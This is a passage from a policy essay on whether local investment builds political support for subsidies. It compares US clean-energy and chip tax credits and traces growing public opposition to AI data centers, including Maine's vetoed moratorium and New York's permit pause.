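| *Unrequited Love* | Places just above and below the cutoffs for the bonus credit | Down 0.4 points |
| Keuzenkamp and colleagues | Places with and without the bonus credit | None detectable in the Rust Belt |
| Pike | Counties with building under way and counties with only announcements | No clear effect overall, up 2–3 points in counties under both pressures |

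Some of these results conflict less than they appear to. An effect of 2 to 3 points in a third of counties would average just under 1 point across all of them. *Big Investments, No Electoral Reward* rules out an average that large, but it counts factories that companies had only announced, which give voters little to reward. Pike also found that the gains came in places with high manufacturing emissions, while places that depended on fossil fuels did not shift or moved toward the Republicans. That fits the small loss in *Unrequited Love*. The difference may be whether an investment seems to revive local industry, as a battery factory might in a town that has lost its car plant, or to compete with it, as a solar farm does in a town that mines coal.

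Pike's result still needs confirmation, because researchers can divide counties in many ways and one division may show an effect by chance. Even if the effect is real, it seems to be very local. In Michigan counties under both pressures, the Republican vote share was about 1.5 percentage points higher among people who lived more than 21 miles from a project than among those within 8 miles.

Older research suggests that voters reward some kinds of federal spending more. The Center for American Progress cites work by the economist Emiliano Huet-Vaughn on New Jersey highway projects under the 2009 stimulus law. He found that the projects raised the incumbent's 2012 vote share by 1.5 points in nearby towns, more than ten times the Center's estimate for a typical county in 2024. This may be partly because drivers use a repaired road every day and know that governments build roads. Barack Obama,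 who signed the stimulus law, was also on the ballot in 2012, whereas Biden was not in 2024.

### Support for a policy without credit for a politician

A law's survival depends on whether people want to keep it, and they may want to without crediting the politicians behind it. Balkir (2026), in *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions*, found that support for state rules requiring renewable energy rose by 5 points in energy communities. Among Republicans who did not identify strongly with their party, it rose by 10.5 points from a base of about 50 percent. Construction wages rose by 7 percent, which may be part of the reason. Pike, who surveyed the same people more than once, similarly found that approval of the climate law rose by 4 points where building had begun, while approval of Biden did not change.

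Keuzenkamp and colleagues studied the same bonus credit as Balkir and found no change in attitudes to climate policy. Balkir found that the bonus built mostly wind farms, while Keuzenkamp and colleagues found only solar. The two papers also used different comparison groups and measures of opinion. Balkir used survey answers from individuals and compared energy communities only with other places that had fossil fuel jobs. This restriction makes the comparison closer but leaves out many places that qualified for the bonus.

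Even if Balkir is right, more support for renewable energy may not have protected the tax credits. Someone can favor a state rule on renewable energy without knowing that a federal credit paid for part of the local wind farm. If that person votes the same way as before, a legislator risks little by repealing the credit.

### Two battery plants

Bergquist and Shepherd also interviewed local leaders and workers at two battery plants backed by Ford, in Marshall, Michigan, and Glendale, Kentucky. These should have been among the easiest places to find policy feedback. Ford projected 1,700 jobs in Michigan, or one for every 78 people in the county, and 5,000 in Kentucky, or one for every 22.

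Nearly all interviewees recognized the jobs as an important benefit, but most didn't think the plants depended on federal money. They credited the states, which had helped to buy land, connect the sites to infrastructure and attract the companies. The main exceptions were leaders of the construction and electrical unions, who saw the federal role clearly. One leader had trouble persuading members that the Trump administration would roll back policies that benefited them.

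Federal politicians did little to link either plant to federal support. Bergquist and Shepherd found a single tweet that did so, by a Democratic senator from Michigan. The Republicans who represented the two areas criticized electric vehicle policy and warned about China's control of the supply chain.

Local supporters were also confident that Ford had already spent too much to pull out, even if Congress ended the tax credits. This gave them a reason not to defend the credits, whereas sunk investment in Coate and Morris's model gives companies a reason to fight for a policy. The supporters were wrong about Ford, which announced in December 2025 that it would shift both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the workers in Kentucky.

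The people with the most to gain were also hard to organize. Many of the future factory workers did not yet live nearby. Construction workers arrived early, and union members attended county meetings to support the Michigan plant, but there were few of them in a farming area. Their work was temporary and their union would find them the next job, so they had less reason to defend any particular project. Bergquist adds in the Scholars Strategy Network's *Harnessing Local Politics to Ensure Lasting Clean Energy Policies* that even active supporters wanted incentives for "this project", not for clean energy in general.

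Opponents of the plant in Marshall Township already lived there and could contest a local election. In August 2024, three candidates challenged township board members who had supported the plant. They campaigned on its appearance, its environmental effects and other local concerns, and won all three seats by wide margins. Nothing similar happened in Kentucky. The state had bought the site more than twenty years earlier, and Glendale has no elected officials of its own, so opponents had no local decision to fight.

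### Had the benefits simply not arrived?

Supporters of the law can reply that two years was too short a test. Many factories were unfinished in November 2024, and Social Security took decades to gain a large base of defenders.

The surveys give some evidence against this. Gazmararian and colleagues looked separately at factories already operating and found that people living near them were no more likely to credit Biden either. The Center for American Progress reports that even workers on a subsidized Ford project in Tennessee were largely unaware of its federal support. A finished factory is easier to see than a planned one, but people can't tell by looking at it which government subsidized it.

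Bergquist and Shepherd argue that passing the law earlier would not have helped at the two battery plants. Both states had courted carmakers for decades, and the companies announced the Kentucky plant in 2021, before the law existed. This is a good reason to doubt that voters would have credited the law for those plants. It is weaker evidence about whether a settled workforce would defend the plants ten years later, and the surveys did not focus on people who had found work at the new factories.

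The reply is therefore partly right. With more time, there would probably have been more workers with something to defend, and Pike's results suggest that actual construction matters more than an announcement. But people would not have learned where the money came from just because more time had passed. Opponents of the law also had no reason to wait, and they repealed much of it before most of those workers had been hired.

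People may recognize a benefit only when they are about to lose it. The Affordable Care Act was unpopular until Republicans tried to repeal it in 2017, when its defenders rallied around the rule that insurers could not reject people for existing illnesses. Gazmararian told Heatmap that the health law was a poor guide to the climate law, because patients deal with health insurance personally, while a tax credit passes through a company first.

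Direct benefits don't always change people's politics. *Solar Panels and Political Attitudes* followed households in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom over several years. People who began living with solar panels did not change their party, their place on the left-right scale or their trust in government. But these are broad attitudes, and someone might defend a solar subsidy without changing any of them.

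### What carries over to AI

Voters will probably find it at least as hard to tell who deserves credit for AI investment. Private companies pay for most data centers, so the government contributes less, and its help is often a tax exemption that residents never see. Governors may again get more credit than presidents. States grant many of these exemptions, so a voter who credits the governor for a data center may well be right. That credit could help protect a state's tax break, but it would do little for a federal AI program.

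Data centers also offer fewer jobs than the factories that failed to move votes. If the Michigan county had received a data center with 200 permanent staff instead of the battery plant, it would have gained one job for every 660 or so residents instead of one for every 78. The subsidy for each job can be high as well. The Upjohn Institute's *When do public subsidies for clean energy projects pay off* finds that local benefits tend to fall below costs once a subsidy exceeds about $100,000 per job-year, meaning one job for one year. The sales-tax exemption in Van Nieuwerburgh's example was worth about $270 million each time the owner bought a full set of chips. If the chips last five years and the campus employs 200 people:

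$270 million / (5 × 200) = $270,000 per job-year

The comparison is rough because it leaves out construction jobs and property tax. But voters who knew these numbers might be less inclined to reward the politicians responsible.

Residents are more likely to notice a huge data center than a distant wind farm. That could help the data center's supporters if the county spends the tax revenue on something people value, such as schools. But the Marshall election shows that visibility can also help opponents, especially when a local board has to approve the project. Partisanship may matter less than it did for the climate law. Republicans had a reason to keep quiet about a Democratic program, but Republican and Democratic states both offer tax breaks for data centers.

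The climate studies are a weaker guide to how voters would react to a slowdown, because they measure whether people reward the government for a benefit, and a slowdown could take one away. Residents can object to a government order that closes the county's largest taxpayer even if they don't know about any subsidy.

Companies can trace a policy more easily than voters can, so Gazmararian and colleagues expect feedback from this kind of spending to work more through organized interests than through voters. But the two are connected. A company can ask a legislator to defy the party leadership and save a tax credit, but the legislator has less reason to take that risk if voters at home won't know what the vote was about.

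## How Congress treated clean-energy and chip subsidies in 2025

The Republican budget law of 2025, Public Law 119-21, cut short many of the clean-energy tax credits that companies were using in Republican districts. It also raised the tax credit for investment in chip factories from 25 to 35 percent, four months after President Trump asked Congress to scrap the CHIPS Act, which created that credit.

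### The resistance that never came

Before the 2024 election, many people in Washington expected the clean-energy credits to survive a Republican victory. Neil Chatterjee, a former Republican member of the federal commission that regulates energy markets, wrote in August 2024 that repeal was "extremely unlikely", according to the news site Grist. The same month, 18 House Republicans led by Andrew Garbarino of New York asked Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the credits.

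Mihan and Fankhauser (2025), in *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act’s clean energy*, estimated which House Republicans might oppose repeal. They scored each member on the clean-energy investment announced in the district, how competitive the seat was, and the member's environmental record. Fourteen signers of the August letter were still in the House, and based on the scores, another 18 members were possible opponents, for a total of 32. Republicans were about to have a majority of two, so a few defectors could have blocked repeal. Companies had announced $327 billion of investment in Republican districts, 78 percent of the total. Mihan and Fankhauser warned that party leaders might pressure even the signers into voting for repeal, but still thought large-scale repeal would be difficult.

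In March 2025, 21 House Republicans asked in a new letter that any changes be "targeted and pragmatic". In May the House passed its version of the budget bill by 215 to 214. According to Grist, two Republicans voted against it, one voted present and two did not vote. Only one of those five had signed the March letter. Republicans represented 18 of the 20 districts that had gained most from clean-energy investment, and all 18 voted for the bill.

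The Senate amended the bill, and the House approved the final version in July by 218 to 214. Of the 32 possible rebels, only Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania voted no. Mihan and Fankhauser had listed him largely for his environmental record and had found no clean-energy investment in his district.

The signers used the letters to tell party leaders what they wanted, but didn't commit to defeating the president's main bill to get it. Members could not vote on the credits separately from the tax cuts and spending in the same bill. Some from high-tax states also won a higher limit on the federal deduction for state and local taxes, which the House bill raised from $10,000 to $40,000. Their constituents would get that benefit quickly. The House passed the bill by one vote, so any of these Republicans could have stopped it, but whoever did would have taken the blame.

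By then, some of the credits' defenders had less investment to protect. McCarthy, in *Chart*, reports that companies canceled nearly $7 billion of clean-energy manufacturing projects in the first quarter of 2025, amid uncertainty about trade and policy. Clean-energy companies may have pulled back because they expected repeal, much as chipmakers seem to have hired because they expected their subsidy. Canceling a factory also meant there would be no workers there to lobby for the credits.

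### The final terms

To qualify for tax credits under the House bill, most new clean power projects would have had to break ground within 60 days of enactment and start supplying electricity by the end of 2028. The final law gave wind and solar projects until July 4, 2026, to begin construction, and those that started later could still qualify if they were running by the end of 2027. Credits for electric cars ended in September 2025, and most credits for household improvements ended that December. Nuclear, geothermal and battery projects kept their credits into the 2030s. The law even extended some clean-energy benefits (Vincent 2026, *Accelerate Innovation and Investment*).

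The law therefore fell short of a full repeal. A company that owes too little tax to use a credit can sell it to another company. These sales rose to $21 billion in the first half of 2026 (Casey 2026, *US clean energy tax credit transfers up to US$21 billion*). Many of the credits presumably came from projects that companies had started before the law changed. Congress treated those projects better than ones that were only planned, as Coate and Morris's model would predict, although legislators may also have thought it unfair to change the rules for companies that had already built.

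According to Leddy, in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*, Congress raised the chip credit to 35 percent for property that comes into use after 2025 but did not extend the credit's expiration date. Companies still had to begin construction by December 31, 2026, less than six months after the main deadline for wind and solar.

Trump's attack on the CHIPS Act had also focused on its grants. According to the Congressional Research Service, he complained that companies didn't spend the money and said tariffs gave them a better reason to build. Republicans who agreed with him could still raise the tax credit, because it reduced companies' taxes and didn't require the Commerce Department to choose which companies to fund.

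### A vote that local factories did influence

Local industry has sometimes influenced votes in Congress. *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, examines a 2023 House vote on solar tariffs. The resolution would have overturned the Biden administration's decision to block new tariffs on panels that might have come from Chinese firms. American panel makers, which compete with imports, stood to gain from tariffs, while companies that install imported panels stood to lose.

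The study tested whether votes were related to a member's party, the number of solar factories in the district and the strength of local solar developers. Party explained most of the voting, but 12 of the 206 Democrats who voted defied their president by supporting tariffs, and 8 of 217 Republicans opposed them. For each solar factory in the district, a representative was more than twice as likely to support tariffs. Solar factories were important in explaining which Democrats broke with their party, and those Democrats also stressed local manufacturing in their public statements. The strength of solar developers had no significant relationship with votes, though the Republicans who opposed tariffs cited local solar businesses.

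A doubling is a small change in absolute terms because only about 6 percent of Democrats defected overall. If one factory raised that rate to 12 percent, about seven in eight Democrats with a factory in their district would still have voted with their party. The resolution passed with 221 votes, but Biden vetoed it.

It was also easier to rebel on the tariff vote because it concerned a single issue, whereas a rebel in 2025 would have held up the party's whole program. Because the solar industry was divided over the tariffs, a Democrat could support them without appearing to oppose clean energy, and a Republican could oppose them without appearing to favor it.

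### Why chips did better

The two subsidies differed in almost every way that might have mattered.

| | Clean-energy credits | Chip investment credit |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in 2022 | Democrats only | Both parties |
| Expected ten-year cost | Up to $730 billion, including grants | About $24 billion |
| Main security argument | Less dependence on imported fuel and equipment | Chips for weapons and less dependence on Asia |
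| Change in 2025 | Earlier end for many credits | Rate raised from 25 to 35 percent |
| Last date to begin construction | July 4, 2026, for wind and solar not running by the end of 2027 | December 31, 2026 |

Party identity probably mattered a good deal. Republicans had campaigned against the climate law, and voters in their districts gave Biden little credit for it. The chip credit came from a 2021 bill by Mike Crapo, an Idaho Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. But Republicans kept the nuclear credit, which came from the Democrats' climate law, so a law's origin can't explain the whole difference. Republicans may have cared more about which industries a law helped.

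National security was a stronger argument for chip subsidies than for clean-energy subsidies. Supporters of clean energy could also say that the United States should not depend on China, but many clean-energy projects used Chinese parts. The 2025 law restricted credits for projects that relied on certain foreign companies, and the Treasury issued guidance on those rules in February 2026 (Maxwell 2026, *Treasury and IRS Issue FEOC Material Assistance Guidance*). Concern about China helped chipmakers win a larger credit and made clean-energy credits harder to claim.

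Chipmakers also have allies among their customers. In the *AMIC Multiassociation Letter* (2026), 18 trade associations asked leaders of both parties to extend and expand the credit. They included the US Chamber of Commerce and groups representing carmakers, defense contractors and technology companies. A bigger chip supply helps all of them, while taxpayers bear the cost. Clean-energy companies, by contrast, had to compete with oil, gas and coal producers for the same customers. But the letter came ten months after the budget law, so it is better evidence of the industry's unity now than of what persuaded Congress in 2025.

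Unity may not help every industry. The solar tariff vote suggests that members of Congress can find it easier to cross party lines when an industry is divided, because neither side of the vote clearly belongs to one party. Chipmakers didn't need such a division, since both parties already supported them.

The difference in cost gave Republicans another reason to cut the clean-energy credits, because ending them would pay for far more of the party's tax cuts. This protection for the chip credit is getting weaker. The credit has no cap, so it costs more as companies build more, and companies have announced over $825 billion of chip projects. If half of that eventually earned the 35 percent rate, the cost would be:

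0.5 × $825 billion × 0.35 = about $144 billion

Republicans who had voted against the climate law could also hardly take credit for it in Congress, whereas Trump could take credit for the chip subsidies by renegotiating Biden's deals. According to the Congressional Research Service, TSMC and Micron increased their planned investment, which brought their federal awards below 4 percent of that investment. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called that level more appropriate. In August 2025, after Congress had raised the chip tax credit, the government also agreed to take a 9.9 percent stake in Intel. The stake can't explain the increase in the credit, but it gives the government a financial interest in Intel's success.

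Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, because nearly all of them favored chips. Party identity alone might have decided both outcomes, or security alone might have. Votes for the final bill also don't show what members thought of either subsidy on its own. Better evidence would come from subsidies that had some of these advantages but not others, such as an expensive security program that only one party had supported. The comparison does show that heavy local investment isn't enough to protect a subsidy, even when a few votes would save it.

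### Will Congress extend the chip credit?

By early December 2026 Congress had not extended the chip credit, though bills to do so had been pending for a year. One of them, the *Strengthening Essential Manufacturing and Industrial Investment Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Fitzpatrick introduced with three Democrats, would also make producers of chip materials eligible. In August 2026 Crapo and Wyden, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, jointly called for an extension.

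On November 19, Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona, whose states have major chip factories, proposed extending the chip investment tax credit for another five years, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*). The bill went to the Finance Committee. The Semiconductor Industry Association urged Congress to act before the end of the year, and Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, complained that hardly anyone was talking about the deadline.

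Congress had little time left in its lame-duck session. Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026) quotes a list of year-end priorities that includes defense, farming and college athletics, but not the chip credit. Rosenberg's *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities* (2026) reports that Republicans, who had just lost both chambers, had little chance of passing another party-line budget bill. In October, WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026) had said that a bipartisan tax deal was possible but that some priorities might slip into 2027.

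A lapse on December 31 would be only weak evidence against policy feedback, because Congress may run out of time and has often renewed expired tax breaks later, sometimes retroactively. A company that begins construction before the deadline can claim the credit for that project even if Congress never extends it, so its existing investment gives it little reason to lobby for an extension. An extension is worth most to companies planning new projects, and some of those projects may compete with the factories already under construction.

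An extension would support the theory more strongly if it passed with votes from both parties and despite a high official cost estimate. A deliberate refusal would count more heavily against the theory, especially if members objected to helping AI companies. *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* (Michel 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, already argues that letting the credit expire is the easiest way to stop subsidizing data centers. Refusing an extension for that reason would be self-undermining feedback, because the AI boom would have turned people against a subsidy that both parties had supported.

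### AI subsidies under a Democratic Congress

When Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, they are likely to treat chip factories and data centers differently. Wyden, who would normally become chair of the Finance Committee, supports the chip credit but wants to tax data centers. According to the Senate Committee on Finance's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), his draft bill would impose an excise tax on data center operators and end several of their federal tax breaks, with the money helping to support workers. Legislators who support one subsidy may therefore not protect the other, which is a risk for companies that both make chips and create demand for them.

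Data center tax breaks are about as hard for voters to notice as the clean-energy credits were. AI is not yet as partisan as climate policy, but if Democrats come to see data centers as a Trump project, local investment may not keep them from voting to cut the tax breaks. Republicans are also trying to show voters that they will limit the costs of data centers. In September 2026, a Senate Democrat blocked a Republican-led bill on energy costs from data centers because it didn't go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans from data center energy*.

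Wyden's draft would end tax breaks for data centers, including bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in its first year. Businesses in many industries use bonus depreciation and would fight to keep it. But only data centers would lose it under the draft, so a railroad or a farm equipment maker would have little reason to help them.

The president's veto protects data centers more than their popularity does. The 2025 law made bonus depreciation permanent, and until Trump leaves office in January 2029, Democrats would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to take it away from data centers. The chip credit has far more support in Congress, but it ends this month unless Congress passes a new law.

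## Public opposition to data centers and the decisions it has changed

Opposition among US adults to new data centers in their area rose from 49 percent in February and March 2026 to 61 percent in June and July, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. Support fell from 21 to 14 percent. Both surveys asked the same question, and the second had 1,320 respondents and a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the 12-point rise is unlikely to be chance. Majorities of Democrats (69 percent), Republicans (54 percent) and independents (53 percent) were opposed.

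### Why the polls disagree

Other polls give very different levels of opposition. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71 percent were opposed in a Gallup survey in March, at about the same time as Annenberg's 49 percent. Gallup asked whether people would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence", and offered four answers from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose", with no neutral option. Annenberg's respondents could say that they neither supported nor opposed new data centers, and about 30 percent took no side. Among those who did take a side, the share opposed was almost the same in both polls.

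In November 2025, a survey of 1,000 Americans found that about 40 percent supported data centers and about 32 percent opposed them, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). By August 2026, a poll for a technology policy think tank had found 46 percent opposed and 26 percent in favor, according to ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). Data centers had the least support of the ten kinds of development in that poll.

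| Survey | Date | Opposed | In favor | Opposed, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | November 2025 | 32% | 40% | 44% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, first survey | February–March 2026 | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup, from Jones | March 2026 | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, second survey | June–July 2026 | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| ITIF | August 2026 | 46% | 26% | 64% |

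The measured level of opposition to data centers depends on who asks and how, but the trend toward opposition is fairly clear. Heatmap Pro, the commercial research arm of the news site Heatmap, found that strong support for a nearby data center fell from 13 to 4 percent in a year, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*. Pew's surveys found that many people remain unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them (Kennedy 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*), so opinion could still change.

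### Electricity and water, or AI itself?

Most objections seem to concern the building rather than the technology inside it. For *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), Verasight asked 1,000 people what would be on their minds if a company proposed a data center nearby. Fifty-nine percent chose higher energy or water prices and 50 percent chose environmental harm. Only 27 percent chose jobs, and about as many chose tax revenue.

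People's stated worries may not drive their opinions of data centers. About two-thirds of respondents in the November 2025 survey expected a data center to raise local electricity prices. But expectations about quality of life did twice as much as expectations about prices to explain whether respondents would support one. Quality of life can include noise, traffic and how a place looks, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*. If quality of life does matter more, a guarantee that household bills won't rise would remove only part of the opposition.

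Views of AI did not change while opposition to data centers was rising. In Annenberg's second survey, 39 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 42 percent in the spring, a statistically insignificant difference. Even if all of those people opposed local data centers, another group would have to account for the rest:

61 − 39 = 22 percent of adults

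At least a fifth of Americans oppose a data center near them without expecting AI to be bad for the country on balance. Opposition also varies little with AI use. Among people who used AI many times or almost every day, 60 percent opposed local data centers, compared with 64 percent of those who never used it. This weakens the idea that AI's users will become a constituency for building more of it.

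The same survey found that 68 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Advocates of a slowdown may therefore find support for limits on AI itself, but they can't assume everyone protesting a data center shares that aim. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to bring the two causes together in March 2026 with a bill to stop data center construction nationwide. The freeze would last until Congress passed safety and other rules, according to WinBuzzer's *New York Lawmakers Pass Roadblock For New Data Centers* (2026). The bill had little prospect of advancing in either chamber.

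### Maine's veto

In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers. The bill, LD 307, would have stopped state and local permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, while a council studied their effects. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, agreed that a moratorium was appropriate but vetoed this one because it did not exempt a $550 million project in the town of Jay.

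When Jay's paper mill closed in 2023, it provided an estimated 22 percent of the town's tax base, according to the Maine Governor's Office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. After other plans failed, the town spent two years working on a data center for the site. Governor Mills expected it to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The town's select board, county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce wrote in support of it.

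The developer helped organize that support. O'Connor (2026), in *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’*, cites emails in which the developer asked for local letters that would make the veto easier to defend. But the town also had its own reasons. The chair of the school board said the project would raise tax revenue for the schools, although she also urged residents to think carefully about the problems a data center could bring.

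The House then voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, but an override needed 92 votes, according to the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026). A single project that had not yet been built had stopped a statewide moratorium. The project's supporters had not set out to protect data centers in general, and Mills would have signed the bill if legislators had not rejected an amendment exempting Jay. Workers and officials near the two Ford battery plants had a similarly narrow interest, in "this project" rather than in clean energy.

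The project stalled anyway seven weeks after the veto, when Sentinel Data Centers, which was going to operate the site, pulled out (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Developer halts plans for data center at former Jay paper mill*, 2026). Representative Melanie Sachs, who had sponsored the moratorium, called the promised benefits "overstated at best" (Maine Morning Star, *Jay data center on hold indefinitely as company backs out*, 2026). In November the mill's owner applied for new permits. The next day Governor-elect Hannah Pingree said Jay should not be a "testing ground" for data centers (Valigra, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn't be data center 'testing ground'*, 2026), so the same argument about local jobs may not persuade her.

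Subsidies explain little of this. Jay wanted to replace revenue it lost when the mill closed, and on the day of the veto Mills also signed a law barring data centers from the state's business tax incentives. The case shows that the prospect of private investment can create defenders before construction begins, but it is not evidence that public spending on AI created them.

### New York's pause

New York's legislature passed its own one-year moratorium on June 4, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026)). Like Maine's, it would apply to data centers of 20 megawatts or more. Governor Kathy Hochul did not immediately sign it, and on July 14 she issued a narrower executive order pausing certain state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. The pause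 lasts until a state agency finishes reviewing the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities, which Hochul expects to take about a year, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

The order does not cover projects whose permit applications were already complete, and it does not affect local permits. Facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research are exempt (MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*). Hochul therefore avoided a fight with the companies furthest along in the permit process and with universities that wanted their own computers.

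New York had a case similar to Jay's, but much larger. Stream Data Centers wants to build a 500-megawatt, $19.4 billion campus at STAMP, an industrial park in rural Genesee County. The county's development agency predicted about $700 million in local government revenue over 30 years and 1,200 construction jobs, and called the legislature's moratorium an "egregious infringement on our local decision-making rights" (Rivers (2026), in *State Legislature expected to pass moratorium on new data centers*). Hochul's staff nevertheless expected the order to affect the project if it still needed state permits.

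Several reasons may explain why STAMP did not get the protection that Jay got. Jay's project would reuse an industrial site, and its local officials mostly agreed. The STAMP site is next to a wildlife refuge and close to the Tonawanda Seneca Nation. The Nation and the Sierra Club sued in July 2025 to overturn the county agency's approvals, according to the Rochester Beacon's *STAMP project faces new legal challenge* (2025). At least 300 people attended a hearing in March 2026 that ran past midnight. NY Renews' *April 8 Update and Call to Action* says that all but two speakers opposed the project, and that those two worked for organizations that would profit from it. NY Renews was campaigning against the data center, so it had reason to describe the opposition as overwhelming.

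The subsidies gave opponents something to attack. In 2025 the agency approved nearly $472 million in public support for an earlier, $6.3 billion version of the project. NY Renews puts the 2026 request at $1.46 billion and the agency's fees at $146 million. If those figures are right, the agency would collect a tenth of the value of the subsidies it was deciding whether to grant. Such fees create self-reinforcing feedback because they give the officials who run a program a reason to defend it. But the subsidies also produced self-undermining feedback, since the lawsuit challenged them directly.

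Scale mattered too. Companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to New York's grid by May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). STAMP was about 4 percent of that:

0.5 / 12 = 0.042

Hochul could hardly exempt STAMP and still claim to be protecting the grid from the other 96 percent. She was also running for reelection, and high utility bills were a major issue. New York had few of the largest data centers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026), so there were few existing operators or employees to object.

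Two cases can't show which of these differences was decisive, and Mills's personal connection to the area around Jay may have mattered too. The decisions are also more alike than they look, since both governors favored a temporary pause and wanted to spare some projects. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that by early December the stricter New York bill was on its way to Hochul and supporters were rallying for her to sign it. She has until the end of the year to decide.

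### Construction unions and contractors

Construction unions have been the most visible defenders of data centers outside the industry. Newsday reports that the New York State Building and Construction Trades Council, which represents 200,000 workers, liked the labor standards in the legislature's bill but strongly opposed the pause. The bill would have required union labor on data centers. The president of the national plumbers' and pipefitters' union said that Hochul's order "kills good-paying union jobs", according to WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026).

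Employers also opposed a moratorium. In *Statement on New York State Imposing a Moratorium on Data Centers*, Scissura (2026) accepted on behalf of the New York Building Congress that the state needed "guardrails" but said every trade in the industry opposed a blanket moratorium. Marzullo, the business manager of an electricians' union local, made a similar case in a letter to legislators.

These groups could respond within days because they were already organized. They were defending future work, since a pause would not affect construction jobs on projects already under way. Other construction was shrinking, so they also had fewer alternatives than usual. But they lost in both chambers of a legislature run by Democrats, who are often their allies. The labor movement has no common interest in data centers, because teachers and nurses in other unions pay the same electricity bills as everyone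 else and get none of the building work.

The unions objected to delay but not to the wage or environmental rules, so they might accept a permanent regulation more readily than a one-year ban. A cap on total computing power would be harder for them to accept because fewer data centers would be built.

### Ending the tax breaks

Some states have targeted data center subsidies rather than construction. Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois told the state's commerce department to stop processing new data center tax agreements from July 1, 2026, according to Particle News' *New York and Illinois Move to Pause New Large Data Centers*. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul plans to seek the repeal of New York's sales tax exemptions.

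The exemptions become easier to attack as they grow. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks and criticizes corporate subsidies, cites state estimates that they cost Georgia $2.5 billion a year and Texas $1 billion (NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026)). Ending an exemption frees that money for other spending, whereas a moratorium saves the budget little. The states' decisions also follow the pattern we would expect from Coate and Morris's mechanism. Maine, with few data centers, ended its incentives outright, Illinois stopped only new agreements, and Virginia, with a large industry, kept its exemption.

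Ending a tax break is not much of a slowdown, though, since companies would probably build most hyperscale campuses without one.

### Texas and the elections

Local governments in Texas can find it difficult to block data centers. Hill County passed a moratorium, and a developer with contracts to buy more than 800 acres sued in federal court on May 27, arguing that the county had exceeded its powers. The county dropped the moratorium about a week later, The Texas Tribune (2026) reports. Texas cities can use zoning to block a project, but counties usually can't. About 12 percent of the state's existing data centers are outside city limits, compared with almost half of the planned ones. This puts more projects beyond the reach of city zoning, though it doesn't prove that developers are avoiding city rules, because land is also cheaper outside the cities. By the summer, however, the state had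 also paused permits for large data centers, according to Annenberg.

Local officials who approve data centers risk losing their seats. The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed after clearing legislative hurdle* reports that voters in Festus, Missouri, defeated all four city council members who had backed one. But in Jay, Maine, where the project was about one-eleventh the size of Festus's, voters reelected two members of the select board in the same week that the legislature upheld the veto.

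An effect on the national elections in November 2026 is harder to find. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* asserts that opposition to data centers had a "huge impact", but a poll of people's views can't show that those views decided their votes. The news site Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won by wide margins across the country, and most of their candidates would presumably have won without the issue.

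Politicians may still act as if public opposition to data centers mattered. Voters in both parties oppose local data centers, so a candidate risks little by criticizing one. President Trump supports data centers and has accused communities that block them of choosing poverty. Republican officials in those communities now have to side with either the president or many of their own voters.

### From local refusals to a national slowdown

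About 90 percent of public comments on data centers at hundreds of local government meetings were negative, according to *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.* (Udinmwen, 2026). The figure is a good measure of what county boards hear, but it is a poor measure of opinion in the whole county because people who dislike a project are much more likely to spend an evening at a meeting than people who vaguely approve of it.

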